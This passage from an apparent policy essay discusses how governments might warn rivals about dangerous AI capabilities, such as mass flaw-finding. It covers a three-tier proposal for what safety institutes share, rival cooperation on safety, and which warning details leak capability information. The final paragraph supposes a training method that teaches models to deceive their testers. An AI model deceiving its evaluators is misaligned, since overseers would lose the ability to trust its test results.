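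A warning can reveal something about what the sender has even without the scores. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender has a model with exceptional hacking skills. Human experts also find serious flaws, so the sender might report such a flaw in 60% of months if it had the model and in 40% if it didn't. A single report would then raise the rival's estimate only to 39%. But if the sender reported 200 serious flaws in a month, which would happen in 50% of months with the model and 1% without it, the estimate would rise to 96%.

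A government that regularly passed on flaws found by people could hide one found by AI among them. The recipient would fix that flaw but wouldn't know that AI could soon find hundreds more, which may be the most important thing to prepare for.

### What would safety institutes share?

Thurnherr's proposal concerns the British and American AI safety institutes and their partner institutes in other countries. It asks two questions about any piece of information that would be useful to share. Does it include a company's secrets? And could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? The answers sort information into three groups:

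| Group | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and for managing risk | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Test results shared after a model's release, forecasts of capabilities, detailed testing methods | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Withhold from the network, perhaps share with a close ally |

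A capability warning is most useful before a model's release, and it consists mainly of a test result. Thurnherr would withhold such results even from partner institutes, so giving a rival a detailed warning would go well beyond that proposal. A message that named only a flaw and its fix might not go beyond it. Thurnherr also notes that more detailed categories would leave fewer cases unclear.

Testing methods are in the gray area because researchers often need special techniques to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. A foreign institute could use those techniques to check its own country's models, and a criminal could use them to get help with an attack.

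According to Ding, O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 that institutions coordinate confidential disclosures about frontier AI. Such a private channel suits the details of a flaw, which software makers need and competitors don't, but it doesn't suit a message to the rival itself.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues worry that cooperation between rivals on technical AI safety could advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They consider research on verification and on shared protocols among the safer subjects (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

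They also describe an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

### Details that help defenders and competitors alike

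AI defenses are often harder to separate from what they defend against.

| Detail | What defenders do with it | What a competitor learns | Can the sender omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw and its repair | Fix their systems | Little, if a person could have found it | No |
| Signs of an attack in progress | Detect intruders | Some of the model's tactics | Only if no attack is likely yet |
| Time and cost of an attack | Decide what to fix first | Roughly how good the model is | Partly, by giving a broad range |
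| The date by which to finish repairs | Plan the work | Roughly when the model will come out | Partly, by setting an earlier date |
| Benchmark scores | Very little | The size of the sender's lead | Yes |
| Training method and number of chips | Usually nothing | How to build a similar model | Usually |

The encryption announcement of December 2026 shows how difficult the middle rows can be, because cryptographers used the NSA's advice to guess what the companies had found. Experts can make similar guesses from any advice specific enough to follow.

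The separation is hardest when the hazard comes from how developers train a model. For example, an American company might find that a new training method makes its models much better at research but also teaches them to deceive their testers. The warning would have to reach Chinese AI developers who might try the same method, because hospitals and banks can't do anything about the problem. Those developers can't avoid the method unless someone tells them what it is. Washington could describe it without saying how much it improved the model, but a capable laboratory would probably test it anyway to find out why an American company had been using it.
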